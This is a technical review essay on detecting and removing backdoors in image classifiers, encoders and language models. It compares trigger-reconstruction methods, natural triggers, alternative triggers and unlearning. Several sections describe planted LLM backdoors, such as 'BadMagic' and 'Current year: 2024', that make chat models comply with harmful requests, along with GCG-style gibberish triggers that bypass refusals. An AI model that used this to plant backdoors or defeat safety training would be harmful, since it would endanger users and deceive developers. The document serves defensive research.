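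But a natural trigger could also pass this test if it is strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image. The test shows that a group of features dominates the output, but it doesn't establish that poisoning caused that dominance.

The triggers that *UNICORN* reconstructed succeeded 95.60% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. On one CIFAR-10 network with a warping trigger, UNICORN's trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN detected 19 of 20 patch models, all 20 filter models and 18 of 20 warp models, and flagged one of 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse detected 19 patch models, 2 filter models and 8 warp models.

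Wang, Mei and colleagues measured how closely reconstructed triggers resemble implanted ones by comparing the features they produce. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction. With the default settings, the scores were 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for a warp, 0.72 for a filter and 0.69 for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels. Pictures of a patch reconstruction also show the right corner and colour.

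These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two sets of images that a model assigns to the same class are likely to have fairly similar features near the output even without a backdoor. Scoring ordinary pictures of the target class, or a natural trigger, would show how much of the 0.72 comes from the backdoor.

### Separating clean features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor's features and have to try one label after another. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, proposed a method, BTI-DBF, that starts with the features the model uses to classify clean images correctly. It looks for a mask m that minimises:

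ℓ(y, B(m · a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m) · a))

Here y is the image's true label. The selected features should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the remaining features should lead to a wrong classification. BTI-DBF treats the remaining features as the backdoor's features. It then trains a generator, a network that alters images, to keep the selected features unchanged and change the remaining ones as much as possible.

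Xu, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of m, so the search can lower the score by selecting nearly every feature. In one patch-backdoored model, the mask filled 8,054 of a possible 8,192 units. The classifier gets almost nothing from the remaining features, so its loss approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes. The measured loss was 2.17. The nearly empty remainder therefore looks like a set of features that misleads the model.

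Out of 20 models for each trigger, BTI-DBF detected 5 with patches, 7 with warps and none with blended patterns. It detected 19 with per-image patterns and all 20 with reduced colour levels. Adding a size penalty to the mask raised the counts to 18 for patches, 18 for warps and 20 for blended patterns. Neither version flagged any of the 20 clean models of that architecture.

There is less evidence on how closely the reconstructed triggers resemble the implanted ones. *REFINE* (2025) shows that BTI-DBF recovers a patch well, but that its reconstruction of a blended pattern differs significantly from the implanted one. The repair results in *BAN* are consistent with this. After a repair based on BTI-DBF, the patch succeeded 13.12% of the time and the blended trigger still succeeded every time. *BAN* gives no success rate for the reconstructed triggers themselves.

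Xu, Liu and colleagues' detector, also called BAN, doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It slightly changes the model's weights to maximize its errors on clean images. These errors spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrate in the target label in a backdoored one. BAN strengthens this effect by keeping only the features that a size-limited mask leaves out, and flags the model if one label dominates. It can therefore detect backdoors very accurately, but the auditor learns nothing about what the trigger looks like.

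### The right corner but the wrong shape

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents DECREE, a method that extends the search to models that have no target label. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models use. The attacker trains the encoder to give every triggered picture nearly the same embedding as a chosen target, such as a photograph of a truck. A classifier later built on the encoder tends to label those pictures "truck".

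DECREE looks for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings of different pictures almost identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The implanted trigger raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 in one backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE flags an encoder if the patch it finds is less than 10% of the largest possible size. It detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

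The implanted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The reconstructed pixels clustered towards that corner in backdoored encoders, though they did not form a square, and spread over the whole picture in clean ones. The reconstructions were also much smaller than the implanted triggers. Their average mask size was equivalent to 38 full pixels out of 100 for a 10×10 square, and about 50 out of 196 for a 14×14 square. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns only part of the trigger, and argue that detection doesn't require an exact reconstruction.

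The DECREE paper does not report how often its reconstructed patches fooled a classifier built on the encoder. This matters because DECREE requires the embeddings to resemble each other but does not check whether they resemble the attacker's target. For a similar attack, *UNICORN* reports that its reconstructed patches fooled downstream classifiers 97.01% of the time, compared with 97.87% for the implanted trigger. Unlike DECREE's search, UNICORN's used an example image of each target class.

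DECREE still searches for a patch, and it missed an attack that spread its trigger across the whole image. The smallest patch it found for that attack scored about 0.23, more than twice the threshold below which it flags a backdoor.

### What a wider search costs

A wider search can find more implanted triggers, but it can also find more unintended ones. Suppose a scanner flags a model whenever some permitted transformation succeeds on 90% of images. If a second scanner permits additional transformations under the same rule, a perfect search will flag every model the first scanner flagged, including the clean ones, and may flag others, both backdoored and clean.

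Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the effect of loosening FeatureRE's limits on 20 clean models and 20 with per-image triggers. Raising the limit on changes to the image from 0.05 to 0.35 increased detections from 18 to 20 and false alarms from 0 to 3. Allowing the mask to cover 10% of the features instead of 3% increased detections from 17 to 19 and false alarms from 0 to 2. Overall accuracy stayed at 90% or above, so loosening the limits did little harm in their tests.

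It was larger when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the methods on three network architectures. The table shows their CIFAR-10 counts added together. The BTI-DBF results are for the corrected version, which includes the size penalty on its mask.

| Method | Patch or blended triggers detected (of 120) | Warp, per-image or colour-level triggers detected (of 180) | Clean models wrongly flagged (of 60) |
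|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 |
| TABOR | 115 | 38 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 104 | 139 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 108 | 152 | 9 |
| BAN | 114 | 176 | 0 |

All three methods that search for a wider range of triggers detected many more of the complex ones than the patch searches did, but they raised false alarms that the patch searches avoided. On one architecture, UNICORN flagged 8 of 20 models with the colour-level trigger and 8 of 20 clean models, so its alarms there did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The wider searches also missed more of the simple triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that patch backdoors leave weaker traces in the internal features that these methods rely on.

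False alarms matter even more when few models are backdoored. At the rates in the table, if 50 of 1,000 models were backdoored, UNICORN would flag about 40 of them and about 317 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed BAN, made these comparisons and chose the settings for the rival methods. UNICORN's developers had found that it wrongly flagged one clean model in 20. But Xu, Liu and colleagues found that, with the default settings, UNICORN's triggers could make any model predict the target label, and it flagged every clean model. They then changed several limits, including a mask setting, which they set to 0.01. If this is the share of the space that the mask may cover, they cut it from 10% to 1%.

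Such a cut could make the reconstructed trigger less like the implanted one. Wang, Mei and colleagues had varied the same limit on a different network and recorded the cosine similarity between the features that the two triggers produced:

| Largest mask allowed | Patch | Filter | Warp | Fewer colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
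| 10% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

A very tight limit excludes the implanted trigger, and a loose one lets the search return something less like it. The best setting was 10% for all four triggers, but the researchers could tell only by comparing the results with the implanted triggers, which an auditor doesn't have.

Later work has not solved the problem. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges that its reconstruction method for image generators can't by itself determine whether a model is backdoored. It adds separate tests, one of which sets its threshold using several clean models. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) found no evidence that earlier methods for language models had recovered the implanted triggers. Reese and colleagues report that reconstruction performed acceptably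 in more than half of the TrojAI rounds but can perform poorly when an attacker makes the trigger look like ordinary data.

Abad and colleagues considered standard adversarial attacks, which make almost no assumption about the trigger's form. Such an attack can make a different change to each image's pixels, and only the size of the change is limited. Even when they aimed an attack at the target label of a backdoored model, they could not assume that it had used the backdoor.

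## The case that any input which activates the backdoor is enough

A search that returns a pattern other than the implanted trigger may still have found the backdoor. A classifier's final step computes the label from the features its earlier layers produce, so two images with the same features get the same label, however different they look. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and ResNet-18, a common image network, reduces them to 512 features before the final step, so many different images must share the same features. If poisoning ties one region of this feature space to the target label, the implanted trigger is only one way of moving an image into that region, and a search may well find another.

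On this view, a mismatch between the reconstructed and implanted triggers is normal. Abad and colleagues compare a backdoored model to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to fewer outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, but no one designs a backdoor that way. Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, because any perturbation that activates the backdoor will reveal it, but that removal is harder, because a defender who neutralises one trigger leaves the others working.

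Counting dimensions shows that many inputs share the same features. Experiments are needed to determine whether a modest change to an ordinary photograph can produce any of these inputs, and whether a pattern that produces the target label does so through the backdoor.

### Triggers made by hand

Sun and colleagues made an early case for this view in 2020. They asked whether someone who had a backdoored model and some test images, but not the trigger or the training data, could control the model as well as the attacker could. They credited Qiao and colleagues (2019) with the idea that a backdoored model has a distribution of triggers.

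Their method begins by making the model less sensitive to small changes, because adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network look like meaningless noise. They add random noise to an image, clean it up with a denoising network, classify the result, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(D(x + δ)) = c)

Here f is the backdoored model, D is the denoiser and δ is the random noise. The next step is to search for a large change to an image that makes this smoothed classifier give any wrong label. In backdoored models, many of the altered images contain dense patches of colour, often in the colours of the implanted trigger. A person crops one of these patches, or fills a 30×30 square with its main colour, and pastes the result onto other images.

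The table shows the best hand-made trigger for each of six models, which Sun and colleagues poisoned in three ways. It also shows triggers drawn from Qiao and colleagues' model of the trigger distribution, and patches cropped at random from the same altered images.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Implanted trigger | Best hand-made trigger | Trigger-distribution model | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
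| Stamped and relabelled | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
| Stamped and relabelled | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Trigger hidden in the training images | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| Trigger hidden in the training images | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Correct labels kept | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
| Correct labels kept | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

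The hand-made trigger worked more often than the implanted one in every case, even when the implanted trigger was black and white and the other class was pandas, so that its colours did not stand out. The implanted trigger then worked 75.80% of the time, while two noisy crops that looked nothing like it worked 88.60% and 83.00%of the time.

These models may have been unusually easy to control. For the four in the upper rows, the researchers took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The poisoning could therefore only connect existing features to the target label, not create a new detector for the trigger, so any other patch that excites those features should also work. The method also did well on models that other people had poisoned for the TrojAI competition. On samples of 20 models from each of four rounds, excluding filter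 triggers, its average success rate ranged from 98.76% in the easiest round to 82.20% in the hardest.

Sun and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on clean models, to check whether the patches were just ordinary adversarial patches that would fool any model. In a user study, fifteen people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors examined 50 TrojAI models. The five who used the smoothing method correctly classified 89% of the models as backdoored or clean. The five who worked from perturbations of the unsmoothed model got 68% right. The other five used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the label, and got 52% right, about the same as guessing. The smoothing group's triggers succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones.

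That gap is good evidence that the patches depend on the poisoning, but weaker evidence that clean models have no such patches, because a person can crop only what the altered images happen to show. Tao and colleagues' automatic search found such a patch in a clean ImageNet model. The hand-made patches also did some harm in clean models. For two clean TrojAI models, Sun and colleagues report only that the model still classified more than half of the patched images correctly. To detect backdoors, though, the method only has to succeed on backdoored models and fail on clean ones, not prove that clean models lack natural triggers. A search with limited power may separate the two better than one that can find a working trigger in any model.

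### The backdoor direction

The hand-made patches show that different patterns can produce the same effect, but not which internal pathway produces it. Abad and colleagues tried to measure that pathway. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images. The four triggers were a 3×3 white square, a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% strength, a slight warp, and a pattern that a second network generates for each image. The classifiers were ResNet-18 and the older VGG-19.

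Their backdoor direction is the difference between the average features of triggered and clean images, μ_trig and μ_clean, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

They then tested whether moving along this direction is enough to produce the target label. They took the features φ(x) of a clean image and, without touching the image, added a growing share α of the distance s by which the trigger moves them:

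φ_α = φ(x) + α · s · d

They averaged the results over 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a model backdoored with the white square. At α = 0, the model gave the target label a probability of about 7%, close to chance for ten classes. The probability rose along an S-shaped curve to about 90% at α = 0.6 and nearly 100% at α = 1, and stayed there for larger α. It varied most between images when α was between 0.3 and 0.7, but every image eventually reached a high probability.

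Abad and colleagues conclude that the direction captures the backdoor's mechanism. The experiment shows that one shared direction can replace the trigger's separate effect on each image, which was not certain beforehand. But d points to where the triggered images lie, and the model labels nearly all of them as the target, so moving that far along d should produce the target label. Moving along the line from the average clean image to the average genuine member of the target class should do so too. The experiment doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show whether the backdoor has its own direction.

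Suppose a network has two features, one that detects white squares and one that detects wings, and both raise the score for "airplane". If the implanted trigger raises only the square feature, by 5, the backdoor direction is (1, 0). A perturbation that raises only the wing feature has an alignment of 0 with that direction, which shows that it is an ordinary perturbation. Now suppose instead that poisoning taught the network to raise the square feature by 3 and the wing feature by 4 in response to the square. The direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the same wing perturbation has an alignment of 0.8, even though it doesn't activate the square feature. To interpret an alignment score, a researcher would need to know how closely real airplanes align with the direction.

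The layer that Abad and colleagues chose makes the second case a serious possibility. They measured features immediately before the last layer, which multiplies the features by a row of weights, w, for each label. If a trigger shifts an image's features by d_x, the target label's score rises by w · d_x. They split this into a part along the backdoor direction and a remainder:

w · d_x = v · (d · d_x) + r

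Here v is the part of w along d. In their models, v was large for the target label and small for the others, and they expect r to be small because the feature space has many dimensions. The main effect of moving along d is therefore to raise the target label's score. Any perturbation that makes the model predict the target label must also raise that score, whether or not it uses the backdoor.

This calculation is also the closest the paper comes to the proof promised in its abstract, that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. It explains why a perturbation that shifts features along d would work, but the claim that very different-looking perturbations can produce that shift rests on the argument about compression. The paper's formal assumptions do guarantee some alternative triggers, because they require the implanted trigger to survive small disturbances such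 as image compression, but those alternatives are slightly damaged copies of the original.

### A search guided by the direction

Abad and colleagues used the direction to look for alternative triggers. An ordinary targeted attack changes an image step by step to make the target label more likely, while keeping every colour value within a fixed distance ε of the original. Their feature-guided attack adds a reward for moving along d, and maximises:

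J(x) = −ℓ(y, f(x)) + β · (φ(x) · d)

The first term is the negative cross-entropy for the target label y, and β sets the weight given to the direction. In the main experiment, β was 1, the search took 200 steps, and ε was 32/255, so each colour value could change by up to about an eighth of its full range.

Each cell below gives the implanted trigger's success rate, followed by that of the alternative triggers.

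| Implanted trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 97.30% / 99.78% | 98.23% / 99.34% | 94.79% / 96.32% | 95.41% / 96.22% | 99.64% / 89.48% | 99.86% / 89.96% |
| Blended picture | 83.98% / 99.53% | 87.08% / 99.76% | 81.17% / 94.19% | 90.74% / 95.27% | 88.00% / 97.52% | 80.98% / 99.06% |
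| Warp | 60.29% / 100% | 63.80% / 99.99% | 53.91% / 98.66% | 55.14% / 99.68% | 86.82% / 96.30% | 75.50% / 89.38% |
| Per-image pattern | 88.32% / 92.36% | 91.11% / 97.98% | 85.56% / 79.96% | 91.58% / 95.72% | 96.42% / 63.44% | 94.08% / 70.82% |

The alternative triggers did better than the implanted one in 19 of the 24 cases. However, the comparison favors them because the search fitted a separate perturbation to each image, whereas the white square is one pattern that works on almost any image. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a single perturbation that worked across many images and models would be the strongest evidence for their view. Neural Cleanse and its successors search for a pattern or transformation that works on many images, so these perturbations would not be triggers by their criteria.

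The changes were also large. The altered CIFAR-10 images scored between 0.19 and 0.25 on the similarity measure SSIM, compared with 0.94 for images with the white square. But on another measure, LPIPS, the alternative triggers stayed well below the level at which people are thought to notice a difference, so Abad and colleagues call them stealthy, though they say stealth was not their aim.

A more basic problem is that the guidance does not seem to have improved the success rate. Abad and colleagues also ran the ordinary targeted attack, which does not use the direction, on the ResNet-18 models. With the same limit on the size of the change, it equalled or beat the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, although their stated settings gave it only 20 steps. On TinyImageNet with the white square, for example, it succeeded 93.20% of the time, compared with 89.48% for the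 guided search.

They respond that the guidance matters because it ensures that a perturbation uses the backdoor, not because of its effect on success. The guided perturbations did align more closely with d, and the alignment grew as β rose. But they also describe the alignment of the two kinds of attack as similar, and infer that the backdoor region is so large that different searches end up in it. We would see the same result if d were mostly the direction of the target class, which every successful attack on that class has to follow.

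Running the two targeted searches on clean models would help decide between these explanations, but Abad and colleagues never did so, in the main experiments or in the appendices. They applied only the implanted triggers to clean models, and take the chance-level success rate to confirm that those models have no backdoor region. That rate shows only that a white square has no effect on a network that wasn't trained on white squares. Networks trained in the usual way are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations even if they haven't been poisoned, so a targeted search might well have succeeded nearly as often on clean models. If it did, we could learn nothing about the backdoor from a 99% success rate on a backdoored model.

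An even simpler check would have been to aim the same search at the other nine labels of a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. If the target label proved much easier to reach than the rest, the poisoning would be the likely cause. The closest result in the paper shows no sign of an unusually easy route to the target label. When the researchers attacked the ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 without choosing a label, the target label was among the least common wrong answers. With the warp, only 1.03% of the attacks ended there. They reason that such attacks cross the nearest boundary between classes, and that the backdoor region is not near most images. As they say, an auditor therefore can't rule out a backdoor just because ordinary attacks avoid its label.

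### Removing the trigger and removing the backdoor

If many patterns lead to the same region, repairing a model against one pattern should leave the others working. Abad and colleagues tested three repairs. BAN, which also works as a detector, retrains the model while disturbing its neurons with noise chosen to cause errors. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains the model so that its intermediate layers emphasise the same parts of an image as those of a clean model. Unlearning, which requires the defender to know the implanted trigger, retrains the model for five passes on data in which 10% of the images carry the trigger but have their correct labels.

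The table gives the success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the first two repairs.

| Trigger | Implanted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Implanted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
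| Per-image pattern | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time when a defence has reduced the implanted trigger's success rate to that of random guessing. But none of the eight success rates for BAN and NAD reaches 90%. They range from 74% to 87% after BAN and from 63% to 85% after NAD.

Unlearning reduced the success rate of most implanted triggers to near chance, but not that of the per-image patterns. Alternative triggers that the researchers had made before the repair often kept working, and new searches on the repaired models again found strong triggers. The older triggers are the more interesting result because they weren't fitted to the repaired model. But they may have kept working because adversarial perturbations often transfer between related models, and a model retrained for five passes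 is still closely related to the original.

The missing control, the same search run on a clean model, matters even more here. Suppose the search reached the target label 95% of the time on a clean model and 80% of the time on a repaired one. The repaired model would then be harder to attack than a model with no backdoor, so it would make no sense to describe the 80% as a surviving backdoor. If the search succeeded only 20% of the time on the clean model, the same 80% would be alarming.

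Abad and colleagues also tried the reverse repair, generating alternative triggers and retraining the model on correctly labeled images that contained them. This hardly affected even the triggers used in the retraining. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, they still succeeded 97.70% of the time for the white square, 99.28% for the warp and 95.73% for the blended picture. When the researchers searched again with the largest permitted change, the triggers they found succeeded at least 99% of the time.

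The per-image pattern's alternative triggers succeeded only 17.76% of the time after unlearning. This may not be a true exception, because the researchers had limited those triggers to a quarter of the change allowed in the main experiment. With that limit, the ordinary targeted attack had succeeded only 22.34% of the time before unlearning, so unlearning may have had little to remove.

The paper explains the failure by saying that the search probes a broad region, so suppressing one alternative trigger leaves the rest. This would be convincing if retraining had suppressed the triggers it used and others had then appeared. Since retraining didn't suppress them, a likelier reason is that perturbations fitted to separate images share no pattern that the model could learn to ignore. Patching in Neural Cleanse, which stamped one reconstructed pattern on many images, did disable implanted white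 squares. The most useful number would be the implanted trigger's success rate after retraining on alternative ones, because a large fall would show that the two share a pathway, but the paper gives only the rates for alternative triggers.

### Substitute triggers in language models

Language models provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can remove parts of a trigger phrase and test whether the rest still activates the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then replaced each implanted phrase with one of ten fragments of it, testing each fragment on 50 harmful requests. Some of the results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B follow.

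| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (implanted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (implanted) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |
| Current year: 2024 (implanted) | 66% | 58% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's influence hardly depends on its exact form, but the figures support a narrower claim. Some fragments work nearly as well as the whole phrase, while losing a single letter can weaken it badly. "BadMagi" worked only 40% of the time on Llama 2, and "adMagic" 16% on Qwen 2.5. Small differences between rates amount to few answers, since a gap of six percentage points is only three out of 50 requests.

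The comparison doesn't include an unrelated word as a control, which would show how often the backdoored model complies anyway. On Qwen, the fragment "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so adding arbitrary text seems to have little effect, and the higher rates for other fragments probably come from the backdoor. On Llama 2, every fragment worked at least 30% of the time. Training on harmful answers may have weakened that model's refusals in general, which could explain part of each fragment's rate.

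Li and colleagues also searched for triggers without using the implanted phrase. They started from three exclamation marks and swapped one token at a time, looking for text that made the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. The triggers they found were mostly gibberish. On a Qwen 2.5 model whose implanted trigger was "BadMagic", the phrase "radi radio titular" worked on 73.89% of 712 harmful requests, compared with 72.78% for the implanted word. Averaged over four attacks, the success rates of the found triggers were within about three percentage points of those of the implanted ones on all five models tested.

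Some of that closeness follows from the method, which kept a searched trigger only if its success rate reached 90% of the implanted trigger's. An auditor doesn't know the implanted trigger's success rate and would have to set the threshold some other way.

The larger doubt is whether the gibberish uses the backdoor. The search adapts GCG, which other researchers developed to make ordinary safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, so it should find such strings in unpoisoned models too. The internal measurements are also consistent with the gibberish working without the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, an implanted trigger moves the model's representation of a harmful request away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. Any safety-trained model has an internal state for requests that look harmless, and the backdoor is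 one way to reach it. Comparing the searched triggers only with implanted ones, on backdoored models, can't show whether both reach that state in the same way.

The repair results are better evidence of a shared pathway. Li and colleagues found the neurons whose activity changed most when a searched trigger was present, about 0.1% of the total, and reduced their weights almost to zero. The implanted triggers' average success rate then fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, although the researchers had not used those triggers to choose the neurons. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed at about 97% of its former level. The searched and implanted triggers evidently depend on some of the same neurons. Those neurons might belong to the backdoor, or they might be part of the mechanism that controls refusal in any model. The distinction matters to an auditor who wants to know whether somebody planted the backdoor,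 but not to a defender who wants to disable this particular attack.

### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

The removal problem looks less severe in one recent study of language models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one known trigger and then checked whether other, separately implanted triggers had stopped working. They used six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion parameters.

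The researchers gave the models eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it cheerful or gloomy, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, adding the trigger to 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

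In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. The control run left all eight backdoors intact, so the models had not simply forgotten them. But removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the two fixed-sentence backdoors in any of the models, and in Llama-3.1-8B even removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other.

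Bouger and colleagues looked for an explanation in how each removal changes the network. For every component of the model, they measured how far its activity moved when they removed a backdoor, using text that contained the trigger of interest. They then added up the differences between two removals:

CASD = Σ |shift from removal A − shift from removal B|

In an invented model with three components, removing the French backdoor shifts the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Removing the German one shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and removing the Bob one shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 for French and German and 0.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.1 for French and Bob. On this measure, training the model to ignore the German trigger should do more to disable the French trigger than training it to ignore the Bob trigger.

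The real models followed this pattern. The smaller the distance, the less often the other trigger still worked, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The measure doesn't include the direction in which activity moves, so it can miss differences between two removals. Causation may also run partly the other way, because once a model stops responding to the French trigger, for whatever reason, its activity on text containing that trigger should resemble that of any other model that doesn't respond to it. And a defender can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires that backdoor's trigger.

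All eight triggers in the main experiments were also strings of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore out-of-place words rather than to dismantle anything the backdoors share. When they replaced the cheerful backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the cheerful one, though removing the cheerful one did weaken the French one. They point out that removal had not transferred especially well between these two backdoors even before the change, so this one pair can't settle the question.

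Some evidence suggests that transfer doesn't require the attacker and defender to use the same training run. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original training, long before Bouger and colleagues added the other six. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the later lower-case backdoor. Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination in which a developer plants harmless backdoors, then removes them in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. A backdoor whose payload is a fixed sentence would probably survive this.

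### What detection and removal each require

The experiments support this view for detection only if the search fails on clean models. Hand-made patches met that condition in the user study, and so did Neural Cleanse when it detected warp backdoors that it could not reproduce. In both cases, an auditor who insisted on recovering the implanted trigger would have rejected a correct detection. A search that can fit a new perturbation to every image may also succeed on clean models, and so may a search for jailbreaking text. Abad and colleagues are right that any perturbation that activates the backdoor is enough, but a defender also needs a reason to believe that the perturbation activated it, and their test for this requires the implanted trigger.

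The view is right about how to judge a repair, because a defender who checks only that a known trigger has stopped working may miss others that still work. That is why Wang and colleagues needed several rounds of patching to disable their nine white squares. It is less clear that many other triggers usually survive a repair, because the most striking figures come from a search that might do just as well on a model without a backdoor. A defender also doesn't always need the exact trigger to repair a model. Researchers have used reconstructed patterns to disable implanted squares and gibberish to find the neurons behind an implanted phrase, and unlearning one trigger has sometimes disabled others. In each case, the researchers confirmed the result by trying the implanted trigger again, which a defender working on a stranger's model can't do.

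## The case that reconstructed triggers are often features learned from clean data

Sceptics of reconstruction start from the possibility that a model from an unknown source contains no implanted trigger. Unpoisoned models still contain natural triggers, which are small patterns that push most inputs into one class, and a good search will find them. Finding such a pattern doesn't show that anyone implanted it, however small it is or however often it works. A better search doesn't solve this problem, because it also finds natural triggers more reliably.

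Researchers have found natural triggers in nearly every kind of model they have searched, but these triggers cause scanners to flag clean models as backdoored anywhere from almost never to over 70% of the time.

### Natural counterparts of implanted backdoors

Tao and colleagues studied 20 backdoor attacks and, for each form of trigger the attacks implant, looked for a natural trigger of the same form in models trained normally on clean data. They downloaded 56 such models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs.

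Their search for image triggers uses two templates. One is the stamping formula, with a mask and pattern that may now depend on the image, so that the trigger can move or change. The other is for changes to the whole image. An encoder turns the image into features, a small trainable layer alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. In both cases, the search minimises:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · k · (D / β)ᵇ

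The first term is the usual cross-entropy for the target label y. D is the distance between the original image and the altered one, and β is the largest distance allowed. The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty. Because b is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply as D approaches and passes β. Distance is measured as the number of changed pixels for a patch, the largest change to any pixel for a blended pattern, and the change in the image's features for a colour filter. Tao and colleagues counted a natural trigger only if its distance was no greater than that of the corresponding implanted trigger.

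The table shows how well natural triggers worked on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, where chance is about 10%. Each figure is an average over the models, using the most successful of the five or six target labels tried on each model.

| Form of trigger | Average success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced by another class | 99.95% |
| Faint encoded message | 95.53% |
| Sunrise colouring | 89.78% |
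| Fixed patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Patch that changes place and pattern | 83.58% |
| Simulated reflection | 79.72% |
| Faint stripes | 68.65% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
| Per-image pattern | 57.73% |
| Warp | 31.50% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that every form except the warp has a natural counterpart, and suggest that the warp differs because it twists fine lines in a way that never occurs in real photographs. The result at the top of the table is less impressive than it looks, because their definition of a natural trigger requires that people still see the original object, and they enforced this with distance limits instead of asking people. A person might well agree that a picture whose left half is an aeroplane shows an aeroplane.

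Tao and colleagues found 315 natural triggers across 56 models, with at least one in every model. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" turned about 90% of positive verdicts negative. They also tested a type of trigger outside the attacks they had collected, a fixed change to an image's frequency spectrum. It succeeded 89.40% of the time on average across 20 models.

A natural trigger found in a clean ImageNet classifier directly challenges the argument that a label nobody attacked needs a trigger with many more pixels than an implanted one. This patch sent nearly 94% of validation images to one class, and it covers about 22×22 pixels of a 224×224 image. The implanted patch it was compared with, from a backdoored ImageNet model, covers about 48×48, so the natural trigger has roughly one-fifth as many pixels.

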